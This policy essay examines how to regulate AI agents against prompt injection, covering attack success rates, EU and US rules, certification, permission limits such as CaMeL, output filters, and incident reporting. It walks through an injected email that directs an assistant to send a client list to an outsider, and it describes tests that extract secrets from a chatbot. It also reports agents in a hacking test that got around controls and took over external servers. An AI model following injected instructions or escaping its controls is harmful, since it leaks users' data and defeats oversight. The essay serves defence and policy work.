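Developers publish some attack success rates, but often in forms that are hard to compare. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic reported results on a set of strong attacks compiled by the security company Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. In the test that Schneier quotes, the newer Opus 5 had a rate of 0.2% for a single attack. If the two tests used different attacks, some of the apparent improvement from 4.7% to 0.2% may come from the tests.

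Testers have to carry out repeated attempts because the single-attempt success rate doesn't reliably predict what a persistent attacker can do. For Opus 4.5, that rate was 4.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 38% of the time, which is close to the measured figure, and within a hundred attempts 99% of the time, which is far too high. For GPT-5.5 in the browser test, the same calculation gave a result that was far too low.

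Newer models may well do better than the seven in the table. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as detectors of prompt injection but did not run their adaptive attacks on either. They also tested models in their own sandbox, and a commercial agent may have further safeguards around the model. Fixed tests would still be inadequate, because a better model or safeguard also needs a test in which the attacker can respond to it.

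### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidential information, and flaws in the model. The article sets no maximum success rate for any of these attacks.

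Harmonised standards supply the details. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, a technical committee drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow the standard have a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show that such a system falls short. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the law.

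The draft standard for Article 15's cybersecurity rules is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). It has been open for comment since 7 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date. The draft states that companies cannot eliminate all risks and that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". It aims for appropriate resilience in line with the state of the art. A company that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may substitute another and justify the choice in its documentation.

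The draft covers some of the right subjects. Its testing chapter has sections on how much the attacker knows, which events in a system's life call for a new test, and attacks by human experts ("red-team testing"). Its section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to set a detailed pass mark for every kind of attack. The balance between subjects is also odd, with separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control corrupted training data, but only one section of about a page on threats specific to generative AI. The draft defines prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention by name.

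A standard like this could give legal protection to a provider whose tests are weak. If the final text lets providers choose their own attacks and pass mark, one could test an agent against last year's prompt injections, record an attack success rate below 1% and claim the presumption of conformity. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment. An authority could still challenge the result, but it would need the expertise and access to run better attacks. The final standard could avoid much of this problem by requiring adaptive attacks and a minimum level of effort.

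None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect for most systems in August 2026, but an EU regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. If the standard appears on schedule, providers of stand-alone systems will have almost eleven months to apply it.

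Many agents will fall outside Article 15 even then. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is intended for a listed use, such as education or recruitment. The recruitment tool that a hidden line in a CV can manipulate would normally be covered, but a general assistant that reads its owner's email normally would not, even though a successful attack on it could do more damage.

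Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. This objection applies strongly to certificates. A company can assess a CV-screening tool for a known purpose, but a user may connect a general agent to a bank account the day after the assessment.

### Senator Warner's bill

US Senator Mark Warner has proposed independent certification of consumer agents. He published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June and introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill is framed as consumer protection but would also change how online platforms compete. Large platforms would have to let users send an agent of their choice to shop, post or manage an account for them. In return, companies that provide agents would have to register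 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and their agents would owe users a set of duties.

The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let the FTC recognise independent bodies that publish standards for agents and periodically assess whether agents meet them. An agent with a valid certificate would have a "rebuttable presumption" that it complies with its duties, much as under the EU's system. These duties include reasonably protecting users' data, avoiding reasonably foreseeable harm and acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

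Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, describes the bill as directing the FTC to create the certification bodies, but the June draft only permits the agency to recognise them. The draft also lets the FTC accept a provider's own declaration at registration, with an evaluation due within 180 days. If the FTC used that option, an agent could operate on large platforms for almost six months before anyone outside the provider examined it.

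The draft tries to prevent the kind of dependence that contributed to the 737 MAX disasters. It would bar any company that provides agents or runs a large platform from owning or controlling a certification body, or supplying most of its revenue. The rule is useful, but a certifier could still earn 45% of its income from each of two providers and be reluctant to fail either. The FTC could reduce this pressure by assigning certifiers to providers, or by repeating some of the tests itself, as NHTSA does with cars.

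The draft does not specify what an assessment must include. It mentions neither adaptive attacks nor a maximum success rate for attacks, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists prompt injection among the issues that the introduced bill leaves unresolved. A certifier could set a demanding standard itself, but if providers can choose between several certifiers, they have a reason to pick the most lenient one. The FTC would therefore need to set a minimum standard.

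Two other bills would require or encourage testing. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require the most advanced models to be tested in a secure environment before deployment, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced in September, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards that cover, among other things, how to evaluate an agent's security. Sabin reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. She notes that AI bills have made little progress in Congress this session.

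### A useful certificate

A certificate can truthfully state how often an attacker succeeded against a product, provided it describes both. No test can support a certificate that simply calls an agent "secure against prompt injection", and the proofs that perfect prevention is impossible are a further reason to distrust one. The example below uses a made-up email agent and results.

| Item | Example |
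|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.2, with access to email and a calendar but not to payments |
| Successful attack | The agent sends private data to an outsider |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows how the defences work but cannot see the model's weights |
| Attacker's effort | A named attacking model with $50 of computing per task, plus 200 hours of expert work |
| Attempts | Up to 64 per task, each revised after the last |
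| Result | Success on 24 of 1,000 tasks, or 2.4% (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 3.6%) |
| False alarms | The agent refuses to process 3% of harmless emails |
| Date of test | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or defences change |

A test result must state the attacker's effort and the number of attempts, because attacks on the same defence can succeed 1% or 95% of the time depending on both, as Nasr and colleagues found. If every certifier used the same attacker and budget, buyers could compare two agents. The certifier should generate new attacks for each test, so that developers cannot train their models on them beforehand.

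A certificate has to report the false alarm rate, because an agent that rejected every message would block every attack. False alarms are a practical problem with current filters. When Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to detect injections, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score but wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5% but had a lower overall score. A small detector trained for the task did better than both, with false alarms on 1% to 7% of pages depending on the format. But its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages, so it may do less well elsewhere.

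The expiry date matters more for an agent than for a car. An adaptive test measures how often one attacker succeeds, and a more capable attacker may succeed more often. Even if no attack had worked in the 1,000 tasks of the example, the true success rate for that attacker could still be about 0.3%, and the test would put no upper limit on the rate for a better one. Attackers will have better AI models next year. Six months is a guess, since nobody has measured how quickly such results go out of date. A regulator could find out by retesting a sample of certified agents every few months with the newest attacking models.

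Frequent adaptive tests cost money, and this again burdens small firms most. Automated attackers should keep the cost down, and a certifier could retest only the parts that a change affects. But a developer that updates its model every few weeks could not wait for a full assessment each time. A reasonable compromise would be to run a quick automated test on every update and a full test with human experts at longer intervals or after a major change.

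Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to set a pass mark. Even a limit of 30% after 64 adaptive attempts would have excluded all seven models in the browser test, though Sonnet 5 only narrowly. Requiring the developer to publish the result may be enough for agents that can do little harm. A strict pass mark makes sense for an agent that can move money or delete records, but the certifier should test the whole product, including any spending limits and approval steps outside the model. The developer could then pass by restricting what the agent can do, even if attackers can still manipulate the model.

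## Requiring limits on what an agent can do

A developer who cannot make a model resist every attack can still limit what an attacker can do after one succeeds. These limits do not depend on the model's resistance, so they suit attacks such as prompt injection, which can take an unlimited number of forms.

Rescorla advises assuming that a model will misbehave. The strictest way to follow this advice is to treat an agent's model as wholly malicious, list every tool the agent has, and work out the worst that an enemy could do with them. The answer is often alarming, and it doesn't change when attackers invent a new wording or the developer installs a model with better test scores. Rescorla points out that users who give an agent their passwords, credit cards or files let the model's provider act as them, and an attacker who takes over the model gains much the same ability. If one of the tools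 can run any command on the user's computer, the possible harms have no obvious limit.

### An email assistant with three powers

Suppose Nadia, an accountant, has an AI assistant that reads her incoming email, opens her clients' files and sends messages. She asks it to deal with her new mail. A stranger's message looks like a question about an invoice, but it also contains an instruction for any AI assistant to send the client list to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it requests the client list, and the program around it opens the file and returns the contents. The model then requests an email to the outside address, and the program sends it, because Nadia has allowed it to open client files and send messages.

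This leak requires all three powers, so removing any one of them blocks it.

| Power removed | What an attacker can still do | What Nadia loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' email | Attack from a known contact's hijacked account, or through text that a contact forwards | Help with messages from new clients |
| Opening client files | Steal whatever is in the mailbox itself | Replies that draw on clients' records |
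| Sending messages | Mislead her with a false summary or a bad draft | Automatic replies, since she must send each draft herself |

For many users, sending is probably the best power to restrict, because the assistant can still do most of the work and they only have to check a draft. But the restriction has to cover every channel that can carry data to an outsider, including web requests, shared documents and calendar invitations as well as email.

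The developer can also restrict a power without removing it. The assistant might be able to reply to Nadia's existing clients but to nobody else. Or it might lose the ability to send as soon as it opens a stranger's message, and regain it when she starts a new task. The second rule fails if the assistant keeps notes between tasks, since the stranger's instruction could survive in them. None of these limits protects against other kinds of damage, so a stranger's message can still make the assistant delete files if it has the power to.

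### Narrow permissions and human approval

Under least privilege, Nadia's assistant would get read-only access to one client's folder for one task. Companies often grant much more. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that checked the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The agents' accounts had far more permissions than any single task required. The company's access system was designed for employees with job descriptions and had no procedure for an agent with one narrow task. Reviewers found the excess permissions without any attack having taken place, so an inspector could too.

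The same company kept applicants' raw documents away from the model. A separate step extracted the necessary fields, such as a name or a date, and passed only those to the model. An attacker could still put a hostile value in a field, but had far less room to do so. The system resolved about four in five cases automatically on the same day, while manual processing had taken several days. Guda and colleagues do not compare it with a less restricted system, so it is unclear how much the limits reduced its performance, but it was evidently still useful.

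Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions an agent sometimes needs to take but could badly misuse. The agent stops before a payment, a deletion or a message to a new recipient, and a person confirms it. Ordinary software should show that person the real recipient and attachment, because a manipulated model could describe them falsely.

A law that required approval for every action could protect people less than one that required it for a few dangerous actions, because people tire of confirming things. As an invented example, suppose Nadia's assistant asks her to approve 40 actions a day, or 10,000 over 250 working days. Reading the requests at 15 seconds each would take her about 42 hours. If five came from attackers, only one in 2,000 would be hostile, and she would probably have stopped reading long before it appeared. If the assistant asked only before writing to a new outside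 recipient, and this happened twice a day, she would see 500 requests a year. If the same five attacks were among them, one request in 100 would be hostile.

Some laws already require a human decision. California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from leaving discipline and firing decisions to AI alone (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and stop them, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. An inspector can confirm that an overseer exists and has a working stop button. It is harder to establish whether the overseer pays attention, though a company could insert harmless fake requests and count how many the overseer approves, much as many employers already test staff with fake phishing emails.

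### Designs that track untrusted data

Nadia would have fewer actions to approve if the software could tell which ones a stranger had influenced. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into a privileged model, which sees only the user's request and decides which tools to use, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea.

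Suppose Nadia asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to her colleague Tom. Under CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the summary to Tom. It writes this program before the notes are opened, and never sees them. If the notes contain an instruction to email the client list to a stranger, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return text, and the program has no step that opens the client list.

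A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes through it. Nadia might ask the assistant to send a report to the address in Tom's latest message. If an attacker has changed the address in that message, the program will send the report to the new address without any change to the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore also labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before the assistant uses a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against a set of rules. If only Nadia's colleagues may read the report and the new address belongs to someone else, the software can refuse to send it.

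CaMeL is less suitable when the right plan depends on what the agent reads. If Nadia asks her assistant to do whatever a client's email requests, the privileged model cannot plan the work without seeing the email. Developers can include alternatives in the plan for some requests, but not for every request a client might make.

Estimates of how much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness vary widely. Most come from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with planted prompt injections. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. That figure may understate what CaMeL can do, because the paper ran it through an adapter. The paper's own design completed 59 tasks, but a few attacks succeeded against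 it. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured a similarly large loss. With no defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of ordinary tasks, and 50.4% of attacks succeeded. Under a defence that controls the agent from outside the model, those rates fell to 28.1% and 0.3%.

The choice of model probably explains part of this spread. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested an extension of CaMeL with five models. The loss tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest. The choice of tasks matters too. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more realistic tasks that change as the agent works. An undefended agent built on GPT-4o completed around 50% of them under attack, and every defence tested with GPT-4o made it complete far fewer.

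Tracking data also costs money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied such designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, CaMeL cost $5.40, or about 32 cents a task. Extra checks against misleading screen content raised the total to between $11.57 and $18.37. FIDES, another design that tracks where data comes from, cost $76.07. Newer designs may be much cheaper. *CapLite* (2026) reports a defence for small models that matched CaMeL's usefulness at less than a fifth of the cost. No attacks on it succeeded, while 20 of 13,935 succeeded against CaMeL.

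A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent does very little. With a defence called DRIFT, no attack succeeded on four of the small models, but the agents completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks. A regulator should therefore ask for both the attack success rate and the share of tasks completed under attack.

### Gaps between protected agents

Many products now use several agents, one of which assigns work to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can leak data even when CaMeL protects every agent in it. Their system had to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to one colleague. One agent read the details from a database and correctly treated them as untrusted. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its instructions to a third agent, which treated all of its instructions as trusted. Text that an attacker had placed in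 the database could therefore add a second recipient.

Keeping instructions and data in separate channels between agents closed this gap. In a broader test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The real risk with CaMeL on each agent may be higher than 0.2%, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. An inspector who certified each agent separately would have missed the gap.

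Designers also relax their own rules to keep a product usable, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that a reviewer must scrutinise these exceptions above all. FIDES, for example, has an optional exception for data with few possible values, such as a yes or no, on the grounds that it can have little influence. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but 14 answers can distinguish 16,384 (2¹⁴) possibilities, enough to identify a four-digit PIN. FIDES's own evaluation was run with the exception switched off, so a customer who switches it on cannot rely on those results.

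### Checking what comes out

Tracking data requires redesigning the agent. A simpler measure is to have ordinary software check the model's response before anyone receives it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared this output filter with other common defences. They put three secrets, including a database access code, into a chatbot's hidden instructions. Another AI model then tried to extract them with ten messages per round, building on its most successful attempts. Each extended test ran until the chatbot had revealed almost everything or 500 rounds had passed.

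| Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | Severe leak by round 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal the secrets | Severe leak by round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Severe leak by round 84 |
| Higher priority for the developer's instructions | Severe leak by round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | Severe leak by round 277 |
| All of the above together | Minor leaks in 23 of 5,000 attacks |
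| Output filter | No leak |
| Output filter with all of the above | No leak |

Nothing leaked through the output filter in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for both set-ups with an output filter, but six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.) Some failures were less serious than others. By the paper's scoring, the minor leaks from the combined defences were too small to include a complete secret, so combining imperfect defences had real value.

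The filter works because the developer knows the secrets and can search for them. A persuasive message may fool the model, but it has no effect on a search for a fixed string. For the same reason, the filter misses a secret that the model has paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they scored leaks with the same kind of search. A disguised secret could therefore have passed the filter without being counted as a leak, which makes the perfect score much less surprising. The researchers also did not test conversations of several messages. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

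The experiment is good evidence that a fixed check can stop exact copies of known strings, whatever happens to the model. That would help Nadia a little, because her assistant's filter could recognise account numbers, but nobody can list every private fact in her clients' files. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's reach. If ordinary software stores the database code and logs in by itself, the model has no code to reveal.

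### Mistakes and commercial pressure

Containment works only if it is configured correctly. Guda and colleagues found that an outdated policy had stayed in their agents' document store, so the agents kept demanding checks from customers who no longer needed them. The system also recorded the agents' tool use, but nobody could connect those records to the decisions they had influenced. Attack tests had found neither problem. Swept AI has seen products that stored the model's instructions in the user's browser, where an attacker could rewrite them. OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026, which shared a service and credentials, had a comparable flaw.

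Companies also have commercial reasons to loosen the limits. An agent that completes 77% of tasks and often asks permission must compete with one that completes 84% and acts without asking. Customers notice when the first agent refuses a task, but rarely when it prevents a leak. Release schedules create similar pressure. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. That case concerned testing, not customers' permissions, but a legal minimum could relieve the pressure in both.

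### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the US bill that deals most directly with controls on agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year from enactment to issue standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and controlling the agents on an organisation's systems. Sabin adds that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

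NIST publishes a voluntary, general framework for managing AI risk. Guda and colleagues complain that the practical guides based on such frameworks list what a compliant system must contain but don't analyze how agents fail. US bank regulators left a similar gap in their revised guidance of April 2026 on managing model risks, which excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators call these technologies novel and rapidly evolving.

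Gottheimer's office says the bill "requires" federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Sabin describes a weaker measure that pushes contractors to meet otherwise largely voluntary standards. Federal purchasing could still have a wide effect if developers found it cheaper to sell everyone the same restricted product, but they could also make a special version for the government and keep selling the old one to everyone else.

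The bill has not become law and does not appear to have advanced since its introduction. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Companies including Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox support the Stop Rogue AI Act, and some of them could gain business from it. Infoblox, for example, sells services based on the internet's domain name system and welcomed the prospect of standards that use that system to find agents.

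An inspector could verify some of the proposed duties much more easily than others.

| Subject of the standards | How an inspector could check it | Would it stop the leak of Nadia's client list? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of all agents | Compare it with network traffic and issued credentials, which can reveal a missing agent but cannot prove that none is missing | No |
| Verified maker and operator | Check the agent's digital credentials | No, a manipulated agent keeps its valid identity |
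| Tamper-proof logs | Perform a test action, find its entry and try to alter it | No, but they would show what had leaked |
| Detection of prompt injection and data theft | Measure how often adaptive attacks get past it | Sometimes |
| Power to deny or revoke access | Revoke a permission and see whether the agent's next attempt fails | Only if someone had denied the access beforehand |

Logs are the easiest to inspect. A common method is to store with each entry a cryptographic hash of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so the inspector can see where the log was changed. The inspector should keep a recent hash elsewhere, since someone with full control of the log could otherwise recalculate all of them. It would also help to pick a few decisions at random and try to reconstruct them from the log, a test that Guda and colleagues'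 system at first failed.

The bill, as its sponsors describe it, would do more to make agents visible than to limit what they can do. Nadia's firm could list her assistant, verify its maker and log every action, and still lose the client list. Visibility helps because a company cannot restrict an agent it does not know about, but somebody still has to decide which limits each agent needs.

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closer to requiring limits. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft defines an agent as acting for its user in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Providers would also have to keep real-time records and let the user see them. However, the "scope-limited" requirement could restrict very little if the user grants access to everything with one click on a consent screen.

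Lawmakers could write a more specific duty based on the three powers. An agent that reads outsiders' text and can open private data could be barred from sending anything outside the organisation, except to recipients a person has approved. To test this, an inspector could take Rescorla's assumption literally and replace the model with a simple program that issues hostile requests, such as a request to open the client list and email it to a stranger. The product would pass if the surrounding software refused them all.

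A small developer could afford to repeat such a test after every update. Unlike a measured attack success rate, its result would stay valid as attackers improved, as long as the agent's tools, permissions and surrounding software did not change. The inspector could still miss a hostile request that nobody thought to try, and the test would not detect harm done by the answer itself, such as a biased assessment of a job applicant. The test would also have to cover a product's agents together, because the leak Peters-Gill and colleagues found arose in messages between agents.

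## Reporting, investigating and repairing failures

Some failures will get past every test and every limit on an agent's permissions. The company involved may learn from a failure, but a similar one can easily happen elsewhere. Reporting duties are meant to pass the lesson on, and commercial aviation is the usual model for them.

### How aviation learns from failures

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but it had no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

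The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect confidential reports of safety problems. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report anything unsafe to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before passing the information on. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

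Under international rules, the only purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and assigning blame is a separate process. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Nobody may use its report on the cause as evidence in a suit for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can make them binding through an airworthiness directive, and an aircraft that doesn't comply may not fly.

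Flying has become far safer under this system. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, calculate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement.

The reporting system probably caused a large share of the improvement in aviation safety, but nobody has established how much. Engines, navigation and flight simulators also improved, and some of that would have happened anyway. But investigations often determined which improvements airlines adopted. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground. After a crew in Portland, Oregon, ran out of fuel in 1978 while dealing with a landing-gear problem, the NTSB's recommendations helped to introduce training that teaches junior officers to challenge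 the captain. A US team of industry and government experts, which uses accident and incident data to choose safety measures, credits its work with much of an 83% fall in fatality risk over about ten years from 1998. That figure compares two periods without a control group, so it can't isolate the effect of the team's work.

Even a mandatory fix fails if it addresses the wrong problem. After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual but did not change the MCAS software. A second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

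### Breach notices and identity theft

The effect of data-breach laws is easier to measure, because US states adopted them at different times. These laws require a company to tell people when their personal information is lost or stolen. Schneier (2009) explains in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that having to announce a breach also makes it more expensive for the company, which reduces an externality and gives the company a reason to spend more on prevention.

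Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tested this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using identity theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They compared the change in reported identity theft in states that had adopted a disclosure law with the change in states that had not, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. In an earlier draft, with data up to 2007, they had found a reduction of 2%.

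Data breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so a 6.1% fall in those thefts would cut the total by about 2%. Identity theft cost Americans $56bn in 2005. Breach notification laws required companies to send letters and exposed them to some embarrassment. If losses fell in proportion to thefts, the laws would have saved about $1.2bn a year.

The true effect may be larger than the measured one. A company that has to notify its customers in California has a reason to improve security for all its customers, which also helps people in states without a law and narrows the measured difference between states. A notice may also prompt a victim to complain to the FTC, which makes identity theft look more common. Still, one would expect a small effect from a rule that requires companies to disclose failures but not to investigate or repair them.

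### Who must report, and how fast

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report any flaw in their product that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting its security. The Act's product requirements take effect later. If the maker of an email agent learns at nine on Monday morning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, the maker must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a full notification by nine on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is ready. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

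The maker files once, through a shared platform. The report goes to the national computer emergency team in the country where the company has its main establishment, and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then alerts its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold.

In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final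 report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes a root cause analysis, similar to an aviation investigation, but the company carries it out itself.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. It will matter little until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission had still not published its final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared this summer. The European Commission's (2025) consultation draft requires reports only of "serious" incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a company using a high-risk system would have to tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. In sectors with their own equivalent reporting duties, such as finance, only incidents that infringed fundamental rights would have to be reported under the AI Act.

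In the United States, reporting duties come mainly from the states.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | A flaw under active attack, or a severe security incident | 24 hours |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
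| | | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | | A death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |

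Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's new AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. The incident-handling practices that three federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

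### Why the state laws missed the Hugging Face attack

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by the research organisation GovAI. New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline next year, but they define a critical safety incident the same way as California, so their laws would probably not have required a report either.

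Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt.

The fourth category requires no injury, but it has several conditions, and an incident must meet them all:

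- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, though one could argue that they used every available means and deceived nobody.
- This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. ExploitGym tested hacking ability, not deception, so the attack arguably qualifies.
- The incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and was a long way from mass casualties.

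A developer would often need a full investigation to find out whether its model had deceived it. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce that information, so a law should not make it a precondition for reporting. They would require a report whenever an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a failure of safeguards. The Hugging Face attack met all three criteria. Because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, a wider definition of a reportable incident would add little work.

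### Was the attack reportable in Europe?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that the Act covered even this one. Coverage depends on how one reads the Act's definition of a serious incident and its research exemption.

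An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack killed nobody and did not shut down a power grid, but the agents took over servers and copied private code, which might count as serious harm to property. If they also exposed personal data, the attack might have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

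The case for reporting is much stronger under the Code of Practice. It lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and requires an initial report within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's investigators connected the two intrusions on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 25 July. However, the code is voluntary and cannot widen the definition in the Act. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding either. A developer that had not signed the code could insist on the Act's narrower definition.

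The larger gap is the exemption that MLex (2026) reports for research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly isolated test. A regulator could argue that the test became a real-world one as soon as the agents reached Hugging Face, while the developer could reply that it had never planned such a test.

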